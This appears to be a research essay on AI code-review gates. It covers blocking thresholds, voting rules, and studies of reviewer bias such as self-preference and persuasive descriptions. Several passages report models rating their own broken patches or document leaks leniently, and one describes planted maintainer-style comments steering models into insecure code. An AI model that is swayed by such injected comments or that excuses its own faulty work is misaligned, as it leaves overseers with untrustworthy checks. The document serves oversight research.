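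Reviewers can also miss the same problem because they read the same source. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that wanted to carry out operations such as restarting a job or deleting files. Checkers first read the state of the system, from data that was sometimes out of date. Two different models reading the same source wrongly approved 62.9% of unsafe operations. When the second check used an independent source, this fell to 22.9%. Changing the source made a difference of 41 percentage points, compared with 11 for changing the model. The checkers were small models, and the simulation deliberately included many faults in the shared source, so the exact figures won't carry over to code review.

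The lesson about sources probably applies here too, and it raises a problem for blind review. If three reviewers receive only the refund diff, none of them has the provider's manual, so all three are likely to miss a bug that depends on a rule in it. It might be better for one reviewer to see only the diff, a second to have the shop's request as well, and a third to have the manual and permission to run tests.

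### The price of letting any reviewer block

So far, any one reviewer could block a change, so a defect got through only if every reviewer missed it. Under this rule, each reviewer can also block correct changes. If each of the three raises a false alarm on 10% of correct changes, independently of the others, all three pass 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of them and the gate blocks the other 27.1%. If false alarms are also independent from one round to the next, a correct change needs 1 / 0.729, or about 1.4, rounds of review on average.

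False alarms can be correlated too. Reviewers that make the same mistake about a programming library would flag the same correct changes, and if their false alarms coincided completely, the gate would stop only 10% of correct changes. So under this rule, correlation increases missed defects but reduces false blocks.

A gate could instead require two of three reviewers, or all three, to object before blocking. Li and Hai use "unanimity" for a rule under which everyone must approve, so any reviewer can block, but in the table below, the unanimous rule blocks only if everyone objects.

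| Rule | Defects released, independent misses | Defects released, shared blind spot | Correct changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer blocks | 6.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| A majority blocks | 35.2% | 32.8% | 2.8% |
| Only a unanimous objection blocks | 78.4% | 61.6% | 0.1% |

If reviewers miss defects independently, letting any one of them block a change catches far more defects than a majority vote. With the shared blind spot, the difference shrinks to about seven percentage points, but letting any reviewer block still stops almost ten times as many correct changes as a majority vote. A team that assumes independence will therefore greatly overestimate how many extra defects it catches in return for the false alarms.

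All of these rules treat a review as a vote, which discards much of what a reviewer can provide. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, analyzed such rules for companies choosing projects, and assumed that people can tell each other only whether they judge a project good or bad. A code reviewer can also point to the line where the key changes. If one reviewer objects after tracing the key through the loop and two pass the change without comment, a majority vote releases the double refund, so it would be better to check the objection.

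### When a finding should block

Which rule is best depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let D be the cost of releasing a defect, F the cost of a false block, and p the probability that a finding is real. Releasing the change has an expected cost of p × D. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the block is a mistake only if the finding isn't real. Blocking is cheaper when

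p × D > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + D).

Suppose someone spends two hours checking the finding and restarting the release after a false block. If a released defect would take up 100 hours, the threshold is 2/102, or about 2%. If it would take up one hour, the threshold is 2/3, or about 67%. In the earlier example, the refund reviewer who gave the description its proper weight arrived at 9% and would block at the 2% threshold, while the one who trusted the description arrived at 1.2% and would release.

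The logic that justifies blocking on a 9% suspicion is common in other fields. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this threshold and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraud, earns 2% on an honest payment, loses $20 of goodwill by refusing an honest customer, and gains $20 by stopping a fraudster. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $10 payment only above about 40%.

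Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a gate, somebody has to repair a real bug whether or not the reviewer catches it, so D should include only the extra cost of finding the bug late, not the ordinary cost of the repair. That extra cost consists of the money paid out, the hours spent tracing the fault, and the apologies to customers.

The simple formula also ignores the harm a justified block does by delaying the release. If that harm is B, the threshold becomes F / (F + D − B). When D is no larger than B, blocking has no net benefit, however certain the finding is. A gate therefore shouldn't block on a badly named variable, even when the reviewer is obviously right.

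The formula gives a way to choose between the voting rules. Take 100 changes, ten of them defective, with the shared blind spot and a false block costing two hours. The total cost in hours is then:

| Rule | D = 100 hours | D = 10 hours | D = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer blocks | 305 | 74 | 51 |
| A majority blocks | 333 | 38 | 8 |
| Only a unanimous objection blocks | 616 | 62 | 6 |

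Each rule loses the fewest hours in one column. With one-hour defects, letting any reviewer block is worse than having no gate, since releasing all ten defects would lose only ten hours.

Sah and Stiglitz offer a simpler way to see the choice when there are only two reviewers. Letting either one block and requiring both to object give different results only when the verdict is split, so the choice depends on how often a change with a split verdict is defective. If one change in ten is defective, that share is 23% with independent reviewers and 13% with the shared blind spot. For a defect that loses the team ten hours, the threshold for blocking is 2/12, or about 17%. The team would therefore block these changes if it assumed independence, but release them if it knew about the blind spot.

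Li and Hai found that accounting for correlations between reviewers changed the choice of voting threshold in 41% of their cases. Compared with a plain majority vote, a threshold based on costs alone reduced the average loss by about 13%, and adding the correlations removed another 3% of the original loss. A team that doesn't know how correlated its reviewers are can therefore still get most of the benefit by basing its threshold on D and F.

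### Why severity and confidence both count

In the formula, severity determines D and confidence determines p. A rule that uses only one of them will go wrong in predictable ways. Here are three findings, with a false block again costing two hours:

| Finding | Chance it is real | Cost if released | Threshold | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop may refund twice | 10% | 100 hours | 2% | Block |
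| A log entry shows the wrong order number | 60% | 1 hour | 67% | Release |
| The change may erase payment records | 1% | 100 hours | 2% | Release |

A gate that blocks on any finding that is more likely real than not would block the change over the log entry but let the double refund through. Blocking on every critical finding would catch the double refund, but would also stop the change over the far-fetched finding about payment records. The written severity scales in the published designs take little account of probability, so gates that use them are prone to blocking on far-fetched critical findings. Qodex's rule that only verified findings can block a change blocks too little when verification is hard, because it requires near-certainty even for a defect that would take up 100 hours.

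*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) suggests that a severity label is weak evidence that a finding is real, so one label can't reliably show both how serious a finding is and whether it is correct. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model, and had several models review them. Reviewers other than the model that wrote the material labeled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. Such a label should therefore raise the odds that a finding is real by a factor of only about 1.3. Some of the false alarms may have been real defects that nobody had planted, so the label may be somewhat more informative than this.

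A reviewer's stated confidence isn't a reliable value for p either. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, small models gave a confidence with each verdict, and it was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Larger models may well do better, but a team should check before it relies on the number. It can record which past findings turned out to be real and see how often the reviewer was right when it claimed 90% confidence.

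The team could also skip the formula and choose the cutoff that would have cost least on past findings. Sheng and Ling compared the two approaches on twelve standard datasets in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, and the cutoff chosen from past cases clearly beat the formula on nine. The formula gives the right cutoff if the probabilities are accurate, but they often aren't. Choosing a cutoff from past cases requires enough of them, and few teams have a long record of expensive defects. For the worst kinds, they will have to fall back on the formula and a guess.

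A block usually stops a whole change, so several weak findings can together justify blocking it. If a reviewer reports ten unrelated problems, each with a 1% chance of being real and a loss of 100 hours if it is, none reaches the 2% threshold alone. But the chance that at least one is real is about 10%, so the gate should stop the change.

Often the best response to a doubtful finding is to check it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers doctors who can treat a patient, leave the patient alone or order a test first. It derives two probability thresholds between which testing is worthwhile. For the refund change, the test could be a simulated provider that carries out the first request and then loses the reply. Suppose this test takes half an hour and always gives the right answer. With D at 100 hours, testing loses less time on average than either blocking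 or releasing for any probability between 0.5% and 75%. With D at one hour, that range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. A gate that can only pass or fail a change leaves no room for such a test, but Bernstein's third answer, questions, at least allows for one.

### How cheap rollback moves the threshold

D depends not only on the bug but also on how soon somebody notices it and how much of the damage they can undo. Suppose the double refund would do 100 hours of damage if every customer got the new code and a week passed before anyone noticed. The shop could instead give the new code to 5% of customers first and set an alarm for orders with two refunds. If the alarm goes off within a day, and the harm grows in proportion to time and customers, the damage comes to 100 × 1/7 × 5%, or about 0.7 hours. Restoring the old code takes another hour, so D falls from 100 hours to 1.7. The threshold rises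 from 2% to 54%, so a 10% suspicion no longer justifies blocking.

Rollback reduces only the harm that comes after somebody notices the bug, because restoring the old version stops further double refunds but doesn't recover the money already paid out. If nobody is watching for double refunds, a one-click rollback does nothing in the first week. The same bug may therefore need a 2% threshold at one company and a 54% threshold at another, and a severity label copied from the first company to the second would be wrong.

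Zheng and colleagues give their gate some of this information. Its controller receives the "blast radius" of each operation, meaning how much the operation could affect, and whether the operation is reversible. But the table that chooses which checks to run uses neither, and sorts cases mainly by the age and condition of the data.

F can also change. If an agent can disprove a false alarm and restart the release in twelve minutes, F is 0.2 hours and the threshold for a one-hour defect drops from 67% to 17%, so the gate can block on much weaker evidence. But if developers start ignoring the gate after too many false alarms, as Qodex fears, each false alarm also makes the next real finding less likely to get attention. F should include that loss, which may well be larger than the two hours.

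## Experiments on hiding who produced the work

The calculations so far used a fixed miss rate for each reviewer, but a reviewer may miss more defects in some producers' work than in others', especially in its own. Khullar and colleagues trace this worry to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognize text it had written and linked this ability to self-preference. Designers of a review gate can move the review to another session, delete the producer's name, or use a reviewer that produced none of the work. Experiments suggest that some of these measures help much more than others.

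### Reviewing in the producer's own session

Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias by keeping an action the same and changing its place in the conversation. In the baseline format, a user shows the model a patch (a small set of code changes) in a fresh context and asks for a rating. In another, the same patch appears in the model's own earlier turn before the user asks for the rating. The model can also write a patch and rate it within a single reply. Because the patch stays the same, its style and quality can't explain a change in the rating.

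The experiment also varied where the patch came from. A researcher can paste any text into a model's earlier turn, including another model's code, so this setup could separate code the model had just generated from code it only appeared to have generated.

The main coding task used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects, with tests that show whether a patch works. For a second task, the researchers planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from its maintainers, to steer the model into writing insecure code. They kept only the patches where this worked, then asked the model how risky each one was and whether to approve it. Other tasks covered phishing emails and a simulated company mailbox from which an agent could leak documents. The ten models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

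Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model rated a random working patch above a random broken one. It did so 99% of the time in a fresh context, 92% when the patch appeared in its earlier turn, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken patches. In one setting with planted comments, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure patch. In the mailbox simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak was its own. More reasoning before the rating didn't consistently help.

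The effect was much weaker when the model hadn't generated the code. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 99% in both of the other formats when the code came from GPT-5. Seven of the ten models rated essays they hadn't written more harshly when the essay appeared in their own turn. The layout of the conversation therefore isn't enough to explain the leniency, and the model must also be responding to something in its own text. The computer-use scenarios are a partial exception, because ratings there shifted even for actions the model hadn't generated.

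Running the reviewer in the producer's own session is thus a poor choice, even though the provider can reuse the computation already done for that session. Testing the reviewer on a stored collection of known bugs may not expose the problem, because it wrote none of them in that session. It may do well on the test and then go easy on its own patches. A blocking threshold chosen from such a test would also let too much through. To expose the problem, a team would need to have the agent write and rate new patches, and only then run the real tests. Starting a fresh context is simpler. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, so the size of the effect over hours of work is unknown. For the correctness task, they also picked problems that a weaker model had failed.

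### The same model in a fresh context

A fresh context doesn't stop a model from favoring its own code. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge programs written for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The judge had to say whether a program would pass a particular test, and the correct answer was known from running the program. For each judge, they calculated how often it said its own programs would pass tests they had failed, and divided this by the average rate for programs from unrelated models. The ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5.

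The last figure sounds worse than it is. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably passed very few failed tests in other models' programs, and dividing by a small rate gives a large ratio. The ratio also compares different kinds of failure. When GPT-5 writes a program that fails, the reason is likely to be subtle, and GPT-5 may overlook the same problem again while judging, which would be a blind spot rather than favoritism. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, so blind spots are probably not the only cause.

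Under either explanation, a reviewer running on the same model as the producer is more likely to approve the refund change with the new key in the loop. The explanation still affects the choice of remedy, because hiding the author can't fix a blind spot.

The 99% figure from Khullar and colleagues is consistent with this because it comes from comparing a model's good patches with its own bad ones. A reviewer can rank those correctly while still being too generous to all of them. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges had to pick the better of two outputs than when they checked one output against a list of criteria. A gate where the reviewer chooses between competing patches is therefore more exposed to self-preference than one where the reviewer checks a single patch against the specification.

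### What a name adds

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from their experiment. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then scored one another's selections without being told who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. But models that chose well got high scores from nearly every judge. The researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that mostly used just two neighboring scores. The difference then shrank to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

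They then added a label saying "your own selection" or "another language model", which was false half the time. Models scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. Six of the models both raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the second label, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them under the first.

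This seems to conflict with the finding by Khullar and colleagues that telling a model it had written a patch made little difference. They call the effect weak because average ratings under different labels were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, but that is similar in size to the shift Chae and colleagues found. Labels may also affect ratings of stories more than ratings of patches, because judging a story depends more on taste than judging whether a patch works. Chae and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to work with a checkable answer.

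More recent models also react to labels, but inconsistently. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four unpublished documents, and changed only the name in the filename, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Gemini". Across 10,944 scores, the average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points out of ten, and no model consistently preferred its own name. The effects on individual documents were much larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. A team can't correct for this bias by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, so it makes sense to delete the name.

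### Authors with and without prestige

Most audits of whether the producer's identity matters use scientific papers, and change the author's name and university but not the paper. Two from September 2025 found an effect. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They attributed each paper to invented authors at eight highly ranked universities or institutes and eight lower-ranked ones, and compared the scores.

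Most comparisons were ties, but in the rest, every model favored the highly ranked institutions. For papers the conference accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the higher-ranked institution in 25% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were only 1.7% and 1.1%. One review included the comment, "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon University], so that's a good sign". Results for gender were mixed. Mistral Small favored women's names, while the results for other models varied with the setting.

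A model assigns a probability to each possible score and normally prints the most likely one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared the averages of all possible scores, weighted by probability. By this measure, the small model Ministral 8B favored the stronger institution in 69% of comparisons and the weaker one in 27%, compared with 4% and 1.5% for the printed scores. These percentages count any difference, even a hundredth of a point, so they don't show that the bias is large. It would rarely affect a gate that uses only the printed verdict, but it might affect one that compares a probability with a blocking threshold.

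Prestige also accounts for only part of the effect on decisions. In the four models for which Macharla Vasu and colleagues report these figures, naming a weaker institution turned between 8% and 24% of accepted papers into rejections, compared with naming no author. Naming a stronger institution did the same to between 3% and 19%. The difference between the two was four to seven percentage points, and the rest of the effect came from adding an author at all or from the models' instability. Several of the weaker institutions were in Africa or Vietnam, and the invented author names matched the country, so some of the difference may be due to nationality.

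Howell and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing Harvard and Stanford each with a less famous public university in the same state. They attached 40 invented names to ten papers and collected 80,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of five questions about the papers with named authors. Papers attributed to the less famous universities received quality scores 1.0% lower when the model acted as editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as reviewer. The reviewer also rejected them more often, at a rate of 7.2% compared with 6.7%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Gender alone changed outcomes by 0.3% or less. However, in the reviewer's rejections, the penalty for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points larger at the less famous universities, and this difference remained significant after the correction.

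The presence of an author's name mattered more than its prestige. Naming any author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with blind review, and Popov also found that a person's name in the filename tended to raise scores. Hiding names may therefore make a reviewer slightly stricter with everyone, but this would catch more defects only if the extra objections are correct.

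### An audit that found nothing

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports no effect of author identity. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 with the authors hidden, listed at prestigious institutions, or listed at invented obscure ones. Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, such as a number in the summary that contradicted a table, and counted how many the models found. The odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high with prestigious authors as with hidden ones, and 1.04 times as high with obscure authors as with hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and reviewers who deferred to prestige should have found fewer errors, not more.

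The choice of models could explain the conflict, because some models in the earlier audit barely reacted to affiliation. But the company that made a model is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will react. In that audit, QwQ 32B, which comes from the same company as Alharbi's Qwen model, favored stronger institutions by 23% to 10% on accepted papers, and Mistral Small, a relative of Pixtral Large, did so by 14% to 5.5%.

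Another possible explanation is that the cue was weak. Alharbi's obscure institutions were invented, so they may have had little influence on the model. But this can't explain the result for the prestigious institutions, which were real. Qwen's average score rose only from 7.43 with authors hidden to 7.44 with prestigious affiliations.

A better explanation may be that prestige shifted scores by a little under 1% in both audits, and that they disagree mainly because only one had enough answers to detect the shift. Qwen's average score fell from 7.44 for prestigious authors to 7.38 for obscure ones, and Pixtral's fell from 7.13 to 7.08. These drops of 0.8% and 0.7% are within the 0.6% to 1.0% range that Howell and colleagues found. They could be chance, but a real effect of that size would look the same in a smaller experiment.

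Alharbi's reviewers were also poorly suited to detecting bias. When they saw only the text, both gave every group of papers an average score of 7.0 to 7.2, including groups that human reviewers had scored anywhere from 3.4 to 6.8. With ordinary instructions, they found only 12% of the planted errors. Reviewers that respond so little to a paper's quality may have little scrutiny to relax for a famous author. The error-detection result is still valuable because neither of the other two audits measured error detection, and a gate depends more on whether the reviewer finds the bug than on a small change in the overall score.

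### Whether a gate can hide identity at all

A model can sometimes work out who wrote a paper even after the author's name is removed. Before their main experiment, Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, and GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them. Early versions and news coverage had apparently been in its training data. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers.

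Models can also narrow down who wrote a paper they haven't seen. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a title, an abstract and five possible authors, one of whom had written the paper. When all five worked on similar topics, Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 42% of the time, against 20% by chance. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11%, though each judged only five papers. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the model ranked the real author first 69% of the time, so it was probably relying mostly on topic and on how authors frame a problem. The shortlist makes the task far easier, and Gloire and Mitra got sparse and inconsistent answers when they asked models to name an author without one.

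A code reviewer can also favor a producer without seeing its name. In a second experiment, Popov had the three model families write 90 texts and collected scores with no author in the filename. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from its general strictness and the quality of the writer, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's 0.55 points higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than expected. Putting the family's own name in the filename instead of a rival's added at most 0.16 points on the same texts, so most of the bias in the two models that favored their own family's texts remained when the name was hidden.

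Work can carry a trace of its maker without producing such bias. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple statistical program correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection in 51% of cases, compared with 10% expected by chance. Yet the judges showed no overall self-preference without labels. The trace may have been too faint for them to detect, or they may not have used it.

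A reviewer may recognize its own work by style even when the name is hidden, so a gate could have another model rewrite the work in a neutral style. Chae and colleagues did this with research proposals. It is riskier with code, because rewriting the refund loop might remove the bug, or add a new one, before the reviewer sees it. An automatic formatter can safely standardize spacing and line breaks, but it leaves the logic and the names used in the code unchanged. Using a reviewer from a different company is more promising because it would not be reviewing its own code, although it may still favor a familiar style or a famous producer.

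### The missing experiments on code

Few researchers have varied the identity of a producer agent in anything like a code gate. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) come close in *Bias in the Loop*, where they asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code, one known to be good and the other bad. They added notes such as "Generated by your own model family" or a claim that one piece came from a well-known model. These were two of twelve cues, which also included claims about popularity and expert standards. Several cues shifted verdicts toward whichever code the note favored, which improved accuracy when that code was good and reduced it when it was bad. However, two of the three judges were very small, with three and four billion parameters. The judges also chose between two candidates, the arrangement in which Pombal and colleagues found self-preference strongest, whereas a gate normally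 judges one change.

The closest experiment on single pieces of code used human reviewers. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four snippets, randomly labelled with the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect. Engineers rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it was labelled as a senior author's, but the rank label didn't change how many comments they left. Like Alharbi's result, this hints that identity affects overall ratings more than the search for specific problems, although Butler and colleagues didn't report whether the comments were correct.

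A team could run the missing experiment with its own gate. It would give the reviewer the same sound and defective changes several times, each time in a fresh context, and change only the line that names the producer: no name, a senior engineer, an unknown agent, or the reviewer's own model. If the reviewer misses the double-refund bug equally often in all four conditions, removing the name won't help it find the bug. If, even with no names shown, it misses the bug more often in code its own model wrote than in another model's version with the same fault, the team needs a different reviewer.

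## Experiments on hiding the producer's reasoning and description

Hiding the producer's name removes only a line of what the reviewer sees. Most producers also leave the conversation in which they did the work, the reasoning that led to the result, and a description of the result. The evidence for withholding some of these is much better than the evidence for withholding others.

### Reviewing without the conversation

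The idea of checking work without looking at the original is older than AI code review. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and then revise. A model asked to list politicians born in New York may wrongly include Hillary Clinton, yet correctly answer "Chicago" when asked only where she was born.

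The experiment used Llama 65B and 56 questions like the one about politicians. In one version, the model answered its checking questions with the draft still in view. In another, it answered them in a new prompt without the draft. Without any checking, 17% of the names it gave were right. This rose to 29% when it checked with the draft in view and to 36% when it checked without it. On a harder set of lists, the figures were 12%, 15% and 21%. Hiding the draft therefore added seven percentage points on the first set and six on the second. The method worked mainly by deleting names, including some correct ones, and the experiment tested only an old model's recall of facts.

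Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, ran a similar experiment on 30 complete programs, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. One program, for example, counted Saturdays as business days. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. The later comparison of models reused the same 30 pieces.

Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of findings that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors that the review finds). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is low if either is low. Suppose a reviewer reports ten problems in a piece with five planted errors, and two of the ten match. Its precision is 20%, its recall 40%, and its F1 about 27%.

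| What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work alone, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These are averages over many reviews, so applying the formula to a row doesn't give exactly its F1. The fresh session scored significantly higher than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004). Its leads over a single review in the old session (p = 0.26) and over a fresh session with the request (p = 0.057) were not statistically significant.

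The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. But Song had tested only the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. The fresh session didn't come first in either of the others. Song later audited the records and excluded one run of single reviews in the old session, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song therefore couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. With that run included, all three leads would have been significant. Song deserves credit for a correction that weakened the paper's own claim, but the other runs of this experiment have no raw output to check either.

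Song concludes that a second review is worth doing only in a fresh session. The experiment supports this less directly than it seems to, because the reviewer in the fresh session hadn't reviewed the work before. In the old session, the model doing the second review could see both the conversation and its own first review. A single review with the conversation visible did about as well as the fresh session, so the earlier review may have done more harm than the conversation. If so, a gate that reviews a change again after a fix should leave the previous findings out of the prompt.

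Language may also have affected the comparison. The material was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the old sessions but in English in the fresh ones. The model may reason better in English, but the program that matched findings to errors compared the findings with Korean text, so it may have scored the English reviews too low. Nobody knows which effect was larger. The study also had only one author and used one model to write the material, the errors and the reviews.

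The experiment by Khullar and colleagues is still the better evidence for a fresh context. In it, models overrated their own broken patches when they rated them in the same session that produced them. Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, whereas Song counted specific errors. The conversation may make a reviewer more generous overall without making it much worse at finding a particular bug.

### Reasoning that comes with the answer

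A fresh session may achieve little if the gate copies the producer's reasoning into it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to factual questions, 36.6% of which were correct. It accepted 61.4% when judging them immediately after writing them, 61.7% as a separate judge that could see the reasoning, and 53.7% as a separate judge that saw only the answers. In this test, using a separate judge lowered the acceptance rate only when the reasoning was hidden.

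The main experiment used four sets of 500 questions, two factual and two mathematical. Four models wrote step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer, and ten models judged whether each answer was right, with and without seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues classed GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and the other seven as weak. The table covers one factual set, on which Qwen3-8B answered 23% of the questions correctly. Its percentages are shares of the wrong answers and of the right answers, converted from the paper's shares of all answers.

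| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 16%, 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58%, 74% | 6%, 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 11%, 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 9%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 9%, 44% |

The weak judges accepted many more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day music video. Its reasoning started from a false premise but was consistent from there, and weak judges that read it changed their verdict on the answer to "correct".

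Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, because seeing it raised Claude's accuracy from 76% to 84% and DeepSeek's from 63% to 76%. The judges did get some information from the reasoning, but much of the gain came from rejecting more answers, which can raise accuracy in a test where more than three quarters of the answers are wrong. Once Claude saw the reasoning, it rejected almost half of the right answers. If right and wrong answers had been equally common, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek's would have risen from 73% to 76%. In a gate where most changes are sound, a judge that strict would wrongly block many of them.

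On a set of easy arithmetic problems, where 94% of the answers were right, seeing the producer's reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75% to 95%. Accuracy rose only because the model now accepted 99% of all answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 40% to 87%. A team that measured its reviewer only by overall accuracy could therefore adopt a change that lets most wrong answers through.

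When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all ten judges, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers. This may be the most relevant result for a review gate, because current coding agents are much stronger than DeepSeek-V3.1.

To test what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the start, and to 39% when they came at the end. The statements didn't affect whether the answers were right, so the judge was evidently responding to how the reasoning read. Raw reasoning from a coding agent is often untidy, so passing it on might also lead a reviewer to reject sound work.

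However, these judges had to answer without reasoning first. A code reviewer can trace a value through a loop or run a test, so the effects in a review gate may well be smaller.

### The description and other words around the code

A producer normally writes its description after finishing the work, and the description includes the justification but leaves out the hesitations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of text, though with questions about images instead of code. Fourteen models judged 180 answers with and without a supporting explanation, while the image, question and answer stayed the same.

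On average, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 30% with a plain justification. Deliberately persuasive arguments, written with 41 techniques, had no more effect than the plain justification. The share of right answers that the judges rejected also fell, from 23% to 13%.

Cai and colleagues analyzed this with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily it accepts an answer. Only the readiness to accept clearly changed. In a gate, the producer's text would in effect raise the blocking threshold. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted almost as many extra right answers as extra wrong ones.

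An explanation had to fit the answer to make the judges more lenient. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all of them stricter, so they weren't simply rewarding length. Persuasive explanations also misled judges on questions they could usually answer themselves. On an easier set of questions, the models got 93% right when they answered directly, but persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. The assurance that retries are safe is also specific and plausible, so a reviewer that could trace the refund key might still accept it. But two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so a team should test its own reviewer before assuming it has this weakness.

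The experiment by Shahriar and colleagues did use code, but it varied other text around the code, not the producer's description. Its main dataset had 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and the repaired version of each.

One pair of prompts differed only in the opening statement. The first said that recognizing safe code keeps development moving, and the second mentioned the harm of missing a vulnerability. The models' detection rate was 25 percentage points lower with the first statement. Nearly all of the difference came from that statement, since detection with the second was close to its level under a neutral prompt. A description that calls a change urgent or routine might have a similar effect, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

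Across all the models and all the kinds of text, each extra percentage point of detection came with about one extra percentage point of false alarms. GPT-5.2 changed its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" on nine pieces of vulnerable code, but it named the real flaw in only two. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less willing to object but no better at finding the flaw.

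The models may have had little ability to spot vulnerable code to begin with, though. Half of the C and C++ samples were vulnerable, so a model that flagged code at random would be right in 50% of its objections. The models were right in 49% to 55%, whatever the wording. The experiment shows that wording can change the verdicts of a reviewer that can barely tell good code from bad, but a reviewer that understands the code may be harder to sway. Wording generally affected detection less when a model could recognize the flaw from a familiar pattern than when it had to follow values through the program, as it would for the refund bug.

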